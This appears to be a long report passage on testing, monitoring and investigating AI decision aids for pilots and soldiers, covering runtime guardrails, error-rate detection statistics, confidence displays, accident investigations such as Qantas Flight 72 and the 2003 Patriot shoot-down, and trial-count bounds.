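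The system needs to act while its escape manoeuvre will still work. If pulling out of the current dive would take 800 feet and the designers want at least 200 feet of clearance, the pilot keeps full control until the aircraft is 1,000 feet above the ground. The function that takes over needs only the terrain, the aircraft's motion and one manoeuvre, so engineers can verify it much more thoroughly than a language model or a large vision network. It would intervene in the same way whether the pilot had misread an instrument or followed an AI's wrong advice to descend.

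A newer system reduces the pilot's control gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe software that repeatedly simulates the escape manoeuvre over the next few seconds. It calculates the smallest distance to any limit along that path, and also checks that the aircraft would end in a condition from which it could stay safe. The software then blends the pilot's command with the escape command:

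final command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × escape command.

When the aircraft is well inside the limits, *λ* is 0 and the pilot's command passes unchanged. *λ* rises as the margin shrinks, and at 1 the escape manoeuvre completely replaces the pilot's command.

Working with the US Air Force Test Pilot School, the researchers flew 14 test scenarios over five flights in a modified F-16. The software kept the aircraft within set limits on g-forces, altitude and flight area every time, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Fourteen successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 20%, so the stronger argument for the method is its mathematical proof, which assumes an accurate model of the aircraft and a reliable escape manoeuvre.

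Most wrong recommendations do not break a limit that software can measure. Software can measure height above the ground, but it has no comparable measurement to show that a crew is about to shut down the healthy engine or that a marked figure is a friend. Blocking forbidden switch settings would have prevented few of the failures in *AeroCopilotBench*. For soldiers, software could block fire into a mapped no-fire area. If the map was correct, this would protect people inside the area, but not a friendly patrol outside it.

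### How long a rise in errors takes to detect

A monitor that judges one recommendation at a time may miss a gradual loss of accuracy. To detect one, developers can score recommendations as right or wrong and keep a running total of the evidence, a method called a sequential likelihood-ratio test. Suppose they want to know whether an aid's error rate has risen from 5% to 15%. Each result changes the total by the logarithm of how much more likely that result is at 15% than at 5%:

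- a wrong recommendation adds ln(0.15/0.05), or about 1.10
- a right recommendation subtracts about 0.11, because ln(0.85/0.95) is about −0.11.

The alarm sounds when the total reaches ln 100, or about 4.6. At that point, the results are at least 100 times as likely under the higher error rate as under the lower one. If the error rate stays at 5%, the test has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm.

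Five wrong recommendations in a row would set off the alarm. But if the error rate has risen to 15%, the total increases by an average of 0.15 × 1.10 − 0.85 × 0.11, or about 0.07, per recommendation. The alarm then goes off after an average of about 65 scored recommendations, about ten of them wrong. If the aid gives one scored recommendation per flight, that takes about 65 flights. Combining results from 20 aircraft would reduce this to three or four flights per aircraft, but could hide a fault in a single aircraft's camera.

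The calculation assumes that the test begins when the errors increase. If the aid has first given 200 recommendations at the old error rate, the total will have fallen to about −10, and the alarm will take about 210 more recommendations on average. Developers can shorten this delay by never letting the total fall below zero, but then the 1% limit no longer applies, and the test will give false alarms if it runs long enough.

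In combat, developers may be unable to score the advice, and counting unexamined advice as correct can be even worse than leaving it unscored. Suppose reviewers find only half of the errors and record the rest as correct advice. A true error rate of 15% is then recorded as 7.5%, and the total falls by about 0.02 per recommendation on average. In most cases the test will then never give an alarm, however long the deviation lasts.

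Counting a runtime monitor's warnings is a rougher way to detect a change, but it doesn't require knowing outcomes. With the monitor described earlier, which catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of right advice, a rise in errors from 5% to 15% would increase the share of flagged recommendations from about 9% to 16%. The same kind of test, applied to the warnings, would detect the change after about 160 recommendations on average. But the monitor's false-alarm rate may also rise in new conditions, so more warnings show that something has changed, not necessarily that the advice has got worse.

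### Showing confidence to pilots

A monitor's result helps only if the pilot can use it in time. In the icing experiment described earlier, wrong information did more harm when given as a command than as a report of the aircraft's status. When confidence is low, an aid could therefore show what it has detected without a command.

Showing pilots how a decision aid's confidence changes with the situation can help them correct their response. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, had 30 instructor pilots use a neural-network icing aid in a simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence as it changed. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was not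 working.

These are measured differences in how pilots flew, so they are better evidence than ratings of trust. They do not show that confidence figures would help after a distribution shift, when a wrongly high figure could make the pilot slower to notice the error.

### Helping pilots build a judgement

Forward support gives pilots information to form their own judgement, rather than a conclusion to check. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested it with 32 airline pilots who chose where to land in three simulated emergencies. The pilots were split into four groups of eight. The first group used a table of nearby airports with no AI support. The second received recommended airports once the emergency began. The third saw coloured hints about problems such as strong crosswinds, before and during the emergency, but no recommendations. The fourth saw hints during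 normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

In one scenario, the pilots' destination, Hamburg, closed because of a power cut. The aid recommended Hanover, which looked suitable but was filling up with diverted flights. The aid did not consider traffic, and the researchers had told pilots that it used only the information in the table they saw. They counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic. This report's table also shows how much less time pilots with the aid took than the group without AI in another scenario, an engine failure.

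| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after the engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Recommendations alone clearly increased over-reliance compared with no AI. The evidence that hints were safer is much weaker. If the two designs were equally risky, a gap in the same direction at least as large as six pilots versus four would occur about 30% of the time, and one at least as large as six versus three about 16% of the time.

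Hints and recommendations together seemed to save the most time when pilots could prepare. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, several pilots with hints had already decided where to go in an urgent case. Pilots who received both hints and a recommendation decided 82 seconds faster on average than those who received only a recommendation, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Preparation helped less after the engine failure, because the aircraft had flown on while the pilots dealt with the engine. In the airport closure, pilots had plenty of time, and none of the designs clearly changed how long they took to decide.

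Pilots' stated preferences are a different kind of evidence. Thirty of the 32 pilots said the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the coloured hints, and some found them less patronising than recommendations.

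But the hints also influenced pilots in ways they did not want. The aid marked slightly wet runways in red, including those in Berlin, the airport chosen by seven of the eight pilots who worked without AI. Many pilots said the wet runways were no problem but found the red hard to ignore. One said it had made him look more closely at Hanover. A display can therefore steer pilots towards an airport without recommending one, and pilots' approval of the display does not show that it is harmless.

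Zhang and colleagues tested pilots alone, without a second pilot or the full set of tools in a real cockpit. The aid used a hand-tuned scoring formula rather than machine learning. A learned model can also leave out an important factor, so the study was still a useful test of how pilots respond when an aid does this.

A medical experiment gives some support for keeping recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 doctors and other clinicians to decide under time pressure whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Clinicians made more correct decisions with an AI information summary and recommendations than without AI, although some of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve decisions, but the two kinds of support did not differ significantly from each other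 either. Neither kind of support slowed decisions.

The recommendations appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already formed a view from the information. The pilots' study similarly combined hints with recommendations, and in both studies a recommendation could confirm or challenge a judgement the person had already begun to make. Clinicians preferred the combination of information and recommendations overall, but some thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

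Forward support requires time before the decision. An airline crew has hours of normal flight to consider where it could land, and a sentry may have time to study a street before anyone approaches. A soldier who turns a corner and sees an armed figure has no such time, so a marker may be the only support that arrives in time to use.

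## Why the cause of a deviation can remain unknown

A monitor can show that an aid has become less accurate without showing why. Suppose an aid that marks vehicles starts missing more of them after its unit moves. The cause might be unfamiliar vegetation, a scratched lens, last week's software update or a combination of these. Each needs a different remedy, and a developer who guesses wrong may spend months retraining the aid when the fault is in the lens.

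To find the cause, investigators can preserve the evidence, replay the event, change one factor at a time and compare the event with earlier cases, but each of these steps can fail.

### Preserving the evidence

To explain a wrong recommendation, investigators need to know what the aid received, which software processed it and what the user saw or heard. If the aid misread a picture that nobody saved, investigators can test the aid only on similar pictures. These tests may show that the aid makes such mistakes, but not why it made this one.

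| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Sensor data as it reached the model, with the camera's settings | Was the picture unusual, or did the model misread an ordinary one? |
| Versions of the model, manuals, maps and target lists | Had anything changed since testing? |
| For a language model, its full instructions, the passages it retrieved and its random settings | Did the search find the wrong passage, or did the model misuse the right one? |
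| What the display showed or the voice said, and when | Did the right advice arrive late or in the wrong place? |
| The user's actions, with times | Did the user follow the advice, or act before it appeared? |

Sensor data takes up the most space. A thermal camera that takes 30 pictures a second, each 1,280 by 1,024 pixels with two bytes per pixel, produces about 280 gigabytes an hour. Compression saves space but alters the pictures, so the model may respond differently to the saved copy.

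A recorder could instead keep only the two minutes of data before each recommendation, or about 9 gigabytes. But if the aid overlooks a target, it makes no recommendation, so the recorder saves no evidence of the omission. Developers could preserve some of these cases by also saving randomly chosen stretches of data.

### Replaying the event

Investigators feed the recorded data into the same version of the software. If it gives the same wrong advice, they can study the error. If it gives the right advice, the recording may be incomplete, or the fault may lie in equipment that the replay did not include, such as an overheated processor. The software may also give different outputs for the same input.

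Language models often give different outputs for the same input because they choose words partly at random. The outputs of image-recognition models can also vary slightly, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time and round each result. For example, if a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but they can occasionally push a score across the threshold for marking a target.

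One correct replay doesn't rule out an error by the aid, because the error may occur in only some runs. If it occurs in 10% of runs, there is about a 12% chance that it won't appear in 20 replays (0.9²⁰), and investigators need 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it. If it occurs in 1% of runs, they need 299.

Secrecy can prevent a replay even when the recording is complete. The data may reveal what a sensor can detect or where intelligence came from, so the company that built the model may not be allowed to see it. Military staff with access to the data could run the replay and tell the company only which changes corrected the output, but the company's engineers would then have to look for the fault without seeing the data.

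### Changing one factor at a time

Once investigators can reproduce an error, they can change one factor at a time, such as by restoring the old software, brightening the picture or replacing the background. If a change corrects the advice, that factor made a difference in this case. But editing a picture can mislead investigators, because digitally removing snow, for example, may leave edges unlike any in the model's training data.

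Changing one factor at a time can also miss causes that overlap. Suppose haze and low sun are both present, and either alone is enough to hide a tank from the model. Removing just one of them will leave the tank hidden. An investigator who tried only these two changes would wrongly conclude that neither factor was a cause.

If a decision aid fails to detect a tank only when haze and low sun occur together, removing either condition restores detection. One investigator could then name haze as the cause and another low sun, and both would be right. Testing every combination of conditions would show that the failure requires both. This is practical for a few conditions, but ten conditions that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations.

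### Models that score alike and fail differently

New conditions may be only part of the explanation, because another model trained on the same data might have performed well in them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. These models can behave very differently in other conditions.

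Training usually starts from random numbers, and many different calculations can fit the same training pictures. One network might recognise tanks mainly by their turrets and another by their tracks. Both would pass a test on clean tanks, but only the second would have trouble when mud covers the tracks.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks to label everyday photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. The networks averaged 75.9% correct on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on ordinary pictures did little to predict its score on the altered ones. Much larger networks, first trained on a far bigger collection, were more accurate but had the same problem.

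The researchers found similar differences in medical software that detects eye disease. Two models that differed only in their random seed had nearly identical calibration on pictures from the four types of camera used in training, but clearly different calibration on pictures from a fifth type. Investigators with only the ordinary test results would have had no reason to expect one model to be more overconfident than the other with the new camera.

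Underspecification also makes it harder to test an explanation by retraining. Suppose a developer thinks an aid fails in snow because its training set had too few snowy pictures. The developer adds some, retrains the model once and sees its accuracy in snow rise by three points. If random differences between models have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, as with the pixelated photographs, a gain that large would occur by chance about one time in five even if the new pictures had no effect. Comparing the average accuracy of ten models trained with the new pictures and ten trained without them would cut that chance to well under 1%. Training twenty models is practical for a small vehicle detector but rarely for a large language model.

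### What three accident investigations established

An investigation may find no cause, infer a cause that nobody has reproduced, or find that several causes acted together. The following accidents involved conventional automation, not machine learning, and in both airliners the computers moved the controls themselves instead of advising the pilots. The accidents are therefore evidence about the limits of investigation, not about how often AI aids fail.

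On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it suddenly pitched down, injuring at least 110 passengers and nine crew. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traced the movement to two faults that had to occur together. The first was that one of the aircraft's three air-data units sent readings with false spikes, including readings of the angle at which the wing met the air. The second was in the flight control computers, which normally dealt with a spike by using a stored value for 1.2 seconds but could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so they pushed the nose down.

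Neither fault alone was enough to cause the pitch-down. The air-data fault occurred on two other flights without upsetting the aircraft, and the weakness in the flight computers caused no other known pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours.

The cause of the air-data unit's failure is much less clear. Investigators inferred from the pattern of spikes that its processor had attached the label for one measurement to the value of another, so that some other number could be read as a wing angle, but according to the ATSB they could not determine the exact mechanism. The unit had stored no fault messages, apparently because the same problem had disrupted its memory, and it worked normally after a restart. An AI aid that keeps its own log could lose evidence in the same way, which is a reason to use a separate recorder.

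Investigators then compared the accident with the two other flights. Two of the three events involved the same unit, out of more than 8,000 in service. If all units had been equally likely to fail, the chance of any repeat in three events would have been less than one in 2,600, so the unit's hardware was a reasonable suspect. But both events also occurred on the same aircraft, so the comparison alone could not distinguish a fault in the unit from a fault in the aircraft's wiring. Investigators tested the wiring and found nothing wrong. Manufacturing records were too limited to show how many other units had parts from the same batches.

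All three events also occurred within a radius of 760 kilometres, which misled many people into suspecting transmissions from a naval radio station in the area. The signals at those locations were several orders of magnitude weaker than those the unit was designed and tested to withstand.

The ATSB also judged software errors, hardware faults, heat, vibration and electrical interference to be unlikely triggers. The remaining candidate was a high-energy particle from the atmosphere striking a chip, but investigators could not practicably test the affected units for this at a suitable facility. Finding the other triggers unlikely does not prove that a particle was responsible. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that particles would cause the same rare fault twice in one unit without also causing it in many others, though differences between chips might explain such a pattern.

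Airbus could still prevent a repeat of the accident without knowing the trigger. It redesigned the flight computers' calculation so that such spikes would no longer make the aircraft pitch down. Developers of an AI aid may sometimes be able to do the same, for example by blocking a dangerous output before they understand why the model produces it.

The cause of a similar event in 2025 has only been inferred. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark pitched down for about four to five seconds, probably during a switchover involving the computers that control the elevators and ailerons. This account comes from *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency, BEA, based on preliminary American information. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* cites the American investigators'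 preliminary report of 22 minor injuries and a loss of about 100 feet in smooth air.

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis had found that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data" needed by the flight controls. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reports that operators of some 6,000 aircraft had to arrange software changes. The announcement gives a possible mechanism, but this does not show that radiation corrupted the data on the JetBlue flight.

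More than seven months later, *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, still called a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor". It does not mention radiation or report that anyone has reproduced the fault. It was still sensible for EASA to act on an inference, because it thought an uncommanded movement could, in the worst case, overload the aircraft's structure. The directive bans one version of the computer and accepts another. An air force could respond in the same way to a suspected fault in an AI aid, but only if it had recorded which version each aircraft carried.

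The third case is closer to a decision aid, because people decided whether to fire. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado near the border between Iraq and Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

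The board found several contributing factors. The criteria for classifying a missile were too broad, the crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a fuller picture of the airspace. The board also inferred a further contributing factor, a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment, which it thought was the most likely reason for the missing reply.

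Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat the Patriot case as a commission error and use it to show how an organisation's training and procedures can encourage automation bias. Their account is compatible with a technical explanation. The ATSB counts a factor as contributing if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would have been less serious. A broad classification rule and poor training can both meet that standard. If correcting either would have prevented the shoot-down, it would make little sense to assign 60% of the blame to one and 40% to the other.

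### Dividing up a loss of accuracy

Percentages make more sense when accuracy falls over thousands of recommendations. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time in desert and 75% in woodland, and three quarters of its pictures come from desert. Its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 75%, or 90%. The unit then moves, and half the pictures now come from woodland. Accuracy in woodland also falls to 65%. Overall accuracy is now 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 65%, or 80%.

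An analyst can divide the ten-point loss between the two changes by introducing them one after the other, but the share assigned to each depends on which comes first.

| Calculation | Accuracy after the first change | Loss due to the changed mix | Loss due to lower woodland accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 85% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Change woodland accuracy first | 87.5% | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |
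| Average of both orders | – | 6.25 points | 3.75 points |

The two orders differ by 2.5 points because the changes reinforce each other. An extra quarter of the pictures now comes from woodland, where accuracy has dropped by ten points, and a quarter of ten is 2.5. The analyst ends up attributing all of this shared loss to whichever change they introduce second.

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a group's gains among its members. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, apply it to models that lose accuracy when their data changes. For *n* factors, the share of factor *i* is

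Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum covers every set *S* of the other factors, including the empty set. Here *s* is the number of factors in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the change in accuracy if only the factors in *S* had changed. With two factors, each term has a weight of one half, so the mix's share is ½ × 5 + ½ × 7.5, or 6.25 points. The shares always add up to the total loss, and a factor that improved accuracy gets a share with the opposite sign.

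The calculation requires the aid's accuracy in situations that never occurred, such as the new mix with the old woodland accuracy. Zhang and colleagues estimate this by reweighting existing data. In the example, giving each woodland picture in the old test set a weight of 2 and each desert picture a weight of two thirds produces the 85% in the table. This method cannot estimate accuracy in snow if the old test set contains no snowy pictures.

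Shapley values divide the shared loss, but they do not prove what caused it. The result depends on which factors the analyst chose. Suppose the aid was right 85% of the time in open woodland and 55% in dense forest, both before and after the move. At first, two thirds of the woodland pictures showed open woodland, which gives 75% accuracy. After the move only one third did, which gives 65%. Accuracy did not fall in either kind of woodland, so an analyst who treats the two separately would attribute all ten points to the changed mix of pictures, including the 3.75 previously blamed on lower woodland accuracy.

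Even if accuracy fell within each kind of woodland, the calculation would not show whether leaves, the lens or an update was responsible. Analysts also have to know how the factors affect one another. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts *Y* from *X*. If *Y* determines *X* and the average of *Y* changes, the whole increase in the model's error should be attributed to *Y*. If *X* determines *Y* and the average of *X* changes, the error grows by the same amount, but the whole increase should be attributed to *X*. In general, analysts cannot tell from the data alone which case applies. The method therefore starts from an assumed diagram of causes and assumes that the analyst has measured every relevant variable.

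An attribution is most useful for suggesting what to test. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths among intensive-care patients in the Midwestern United States, then tested it on patients in the South. They had deliberately left many older patients out of the training data, so they knew age was part of the problem. The attribution method assigned about 30% of the increase in error to age. When they trained a new model with more older patients, the gap between the regions shrank by about 37%. This is better evidence than the attribution alone because they changed the suspected cause and measured the result.

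### What users blame

Pilots and soldiers may change how they use an aid long before an investigation ends. Their explanations for a result can be wrong, especially if it comes well after the decision or if they use several aids. Parakh and Feigh studied this with 26 video game players in a naval computer game (*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, 2026).

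Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending an aircraft carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to send to defend, and another how many to attack with. Each player played six games of up to seven minutes, making a decision once a minute. Players could watch the score during a game, but it did not show which earlier decision was responsible.

Scores depended mainly on when players launched their defending aircraft. Launching them late and gradually worked best, but the defence adviser favoured launching several as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of attacks mattered less, but after a bad game many players switched from attacking early to attacking late and kept the same approach to defence. They were much less likely to make this switch after a good game.

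Parakh and Feigh infer from players' actions that they often blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser, but there is another plausible explanation. A player who attacked later may have correctly seen that the defence was failing and kept aircraft back to help, which would mean the player identified the problem but chose a weak remedy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people correct the wrong thing after a delayed failure than that they misunderstand its cause.

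A patrol might use one aid for routes and another for targets. If it is ambushed an hour after following both, the soldiers may stop using the aid that was right. They can tell investigators what they noticed and why they acted, but investigators need a record of what each aid recommended, and when, to find out which one was wrong.

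## How to test the aid and its user before deployment

Unlike accident investigators, testers know the right answers, choose the conditions and can repeat a trial. They find faults more easily if they start with the software alone and then add sensors, people and real missions one at a time, because a new failure probably involves whatever they just added. The table applies this order to an aid that marks enemy vehicles in a soldier's headset.

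| Step | What testers do | A result that should halt the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Define the use | List the terrain, weather, sensors and users, and the errors that could kill someone | Nobody knows how often friendly vehicles will be in view |
| Test the model | Run it on pictures from places and seasons absent from its training | It marks friendly trucks as hostile in snow |
| Test the whole system | Dirty the lens, knock the camera, jam the GPS and delay the data | Old markers stay on the display as if they were current |
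| Test people | Give some soldiers correct, poor and misleading markers, and give others no aid | Misleading markers make soldiers fire on friends far more often |
| Field it in stages | Start with a few supervised units and a low-risk use | Errors are more common than the earlier tests suggested |
| Repeat after updates | Rerun the tests on each new version | The new version fails cases that the old one handled |

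Medicine follows a similar order. Strict rules require staged testing before clinical trials, to limit the risk to vulnerable patients (*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, 2025).

### Deciding which errors matter

The first step, knowing which requirements to test against, is harder for AI than for older equipment. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which the US Air Force requested, describes it as a persistent problem, partly because an AI system's behaviour can change as it takes in more data.

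Machine-learning developers usually start with existing data, whereas safety engineers first specify what data they need, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). The engineers then collect some, study how conditions vary and often collect more. For the headset, the first round of data might show that camouflage nets change a vehicle's appearance more than rain does, so the developers would plan more flights over vehicles under nets.

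Testers need a separate list of dangerous errors because average accuracy can hide them. Suppose a cockpit assistant handles 1,000 alerts, of which 980 are minor faults and 20 are engine fires. It gives the right advice for 970 of the minor faults and 10 of the fires, so its accuracy is 98.0%. After an update, it gives the right advice for 976 minor faults and only five fires. Its accuracy rises to 98.1%, although its advice is now wrong for 15 of the 20 fires. Testers who had set a separate pass mark for engine fires would reject the update.

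### Unfamiliar pictures and damaged sensors

Testers need pictures that the model's developers have never seen. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI systems, requires a test collection that testers withhold from developers. The collection must represent the conditions of use, include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs.

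Withholding the pictures matters even if the developers are honest. Suppose they build 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and try each on the same 300 pictures. If the versions make independent errors, the best will score about 93% on average, by luck. The developers would naturally choose that version and report its score.

Testers should also reserve whole flights, places and seasons for the test, rather than a random selection of pictures. Consecutive frames of a video are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training pictures into the test.

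Testing is harder for the military because companies build the models and government organisations test them. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue that this separation makes many of AI researchers' testing methods inadequate for defence programmes. To reduce the problem, the manual has testers help write contracts that give them access to the model, its training data and its training methods.

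A model that passes in the laboratory may behave differently in a headset, because engineers often compress it to fit a smaller processor. According to the manual, testers should consider the effects of this compression. They also need to degrade the sensors, separately and in combination. For ten on-or-off conditions, they can run six well-chosen combinations instead of all 1,024 and still cover every pair of settings at least once. This is a form of combinatorial testing, one of the methods the manual lists. These six tests would expose a failure that occurs only when haze and low sun coincide, but they could miss one that requires three conditions, and they do not measure how often the aid fails.

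### How many trials are enough

An aid that passes every trial may still fail in service. Suppose it fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent and representative of its use. Its chance of passing all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

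If an aid passes about 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. An aid that fails more often than that would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time. The table also shows how many trials testers need to make the same claim if they allow one or two failures.

| Claim about the failure rate | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
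|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Testers have to decide in advance how many failures to permit. Otherwise, they could keep adding trials until the result looked good enough. If engineers change the aid after a failure, testers have to restart the count because the earlier trials involved different software.

A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but it rejects many good aids. An aid that fails 0.5% of the time, half the limit, has a 22% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure and a 39% chance of passing the longer test that allows two.

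The bound applies to the whole mixture of conditions in the trials, not to each condition. If an army wants to use an aid in desert, woodland and towns, in clear air, dust and snow, by day and by night, there are 18 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each of them takes about 5,400 trials without a failure. If the testers spread 300 trials evenly, each combination gets about 17, and even with no failures the upper bound for any one of them is 16%. An aid could therefore do well overall and still be unreliable in snowy woodland at night.

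### When the bound is too optimistic

Trials are rarely independent. If testers take 3,000 pictures on 30 flights, the 100 pictures from one flight share the same weather, camera and terrain. A common correction estimates how many independent trials they are worth:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *m* is the number of pictures per flight and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same flight. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 pictures are worth about 59 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 5% instead of 0.1%. If all the pictures from a flight succeed or fail together, they are worth only 30. The same correction applies when 30 soldiers make ten decisions each, because a soldier who trusts one wrong marker will probably trust others.

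Simulators make it practical to run many trials, but they test only the situations they reproduce. Suppose an aid passes 3,000 simulated missions, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate in the simulator at about 0.1%. If 2% of real missions involve cloud that the simulator leaves out, the aid might fail on all of those, so the upper bound for real missions is about 2.1%. Running ten times as many simulated missions would lower it only to about 2.0%. A few dozen real flights in cloud would be far more useful.

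The bound can also become too low after deployment if the mix of conditions changes. Suppose an aid fails in half of its snowy cases and nowhere else. If 2% of cases are snowy, it fails 1% of the time, but if the unit moves and 20% are snowy, it fails 10% of the time. If no situation becomes more than ten times as common as it was in the trials, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold. The trials provide no bound on the failure rate in situations that never occurred in them, such as a new kind of camouflage.

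### Scoring the aid and its user together

Testing the aid and its user separately does not show how well they will work together. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a drone that scans roads for mines so that a ground vehicle can choose a safe route. They compared several ways of dividing the work, such as letting the AI overrule a person or having a person approve the AI's classifications. The combined results did not fall between those of people alone and AI alone. Changing the person's role altered the results significantly, even though the AI's technical performance stayed the same.

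This simulation used software rules in place of people. One rule made the simulated person more suspicious each time the AI called a road clear. The simulation is therefore good evidence that testers cannot predict a team's performance by averaging two scores, but weak evidence of how soldiers would behave.

Testers also need an unaided group. If soldiers with markers misidentify 20% of vehicles in haze, the markers may be misleading them, or the vehicles may be hard for anyone to recognise. Comparing their results with those of soldiers who judge the same vehicles without markers helps distinguish these explanations. Testers should assign people to the groups at random and give both groups equal practice at the task itself.

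Many studies avoid an unaided group by asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Twenty used a multi-step design, and 20 used novices. Neither choice suits a test of a soldier's headset, because the soldier is trained and the headset shows the marker from the start.

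Testers need many wrong recommendations to measure how people respond to them. Suppose a new display reduces the share of wrong recommendations that soldiers follow from 60% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, testers need about 95 wrong recommendations with each display, even if every decision is independent. An aid that is right 95% of the time would have to make about 1,900 recommendations per display to produce that many errors.

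Planting errors is much quicker, but soldiers who see a wrong marker every other time will start checking more carefully than they would in service. Testers can instead show each soldier a long run of correct markers before one or two wrong ones. This is more realistic but requires many more soldiers.

### Nurses with misleading predictions

A large study of hospital monitoring shows what average scores can miss. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment for which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. The participants used past intensive-care cases to judge how likely each patient was to need urgent care.

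Each participant reviewed ten cases, under four conditions: no AI help, an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both. They could always see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They rated their concern from 0 to 10, and the researchers scored them by how well their ratings separated emergencies from other cases.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

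The score can fall by more than 100% because it measures a difference. Suppose participants without AI rate their concern three points higher on average for emergencies than for stable patients. The most accurate predictions would widen that gap to between 4.6 and 5.0 points. The most misleading predictions would at best shrink it to 0.1 points and at worst reverse it, leaving participants 0.6 points more concerned about the stable patients.

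Misleading predictions caused errors even in some cases that participants found easy on their own but the algorithm had trouble with. Adding annotations to the predictions made little difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers' further analysis suggests participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, so telling them to ignore bad predictions would probably not have helped much.

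These results cover only the best and worst predictions, so they do not show whether the aid helped or harmed overall. That depends on how often each kind of prediction occurs, as in the earlier break-even calculation for pilots. The study also included only 12 licensed nurses, so it gives little separate evidence about qualified staff.

A different hospital aid had encouraging results in service. In a study of 9,938 patients at one hospital, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) linked the use of an AI warning model to a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the risk of an emergency-team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The study was observational, so other differences between patients might explain part of the fall. The two results are compatible, because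 an aid can help most patients and still cause staff to misjudge a few.

### Joint testing and its limits in combat

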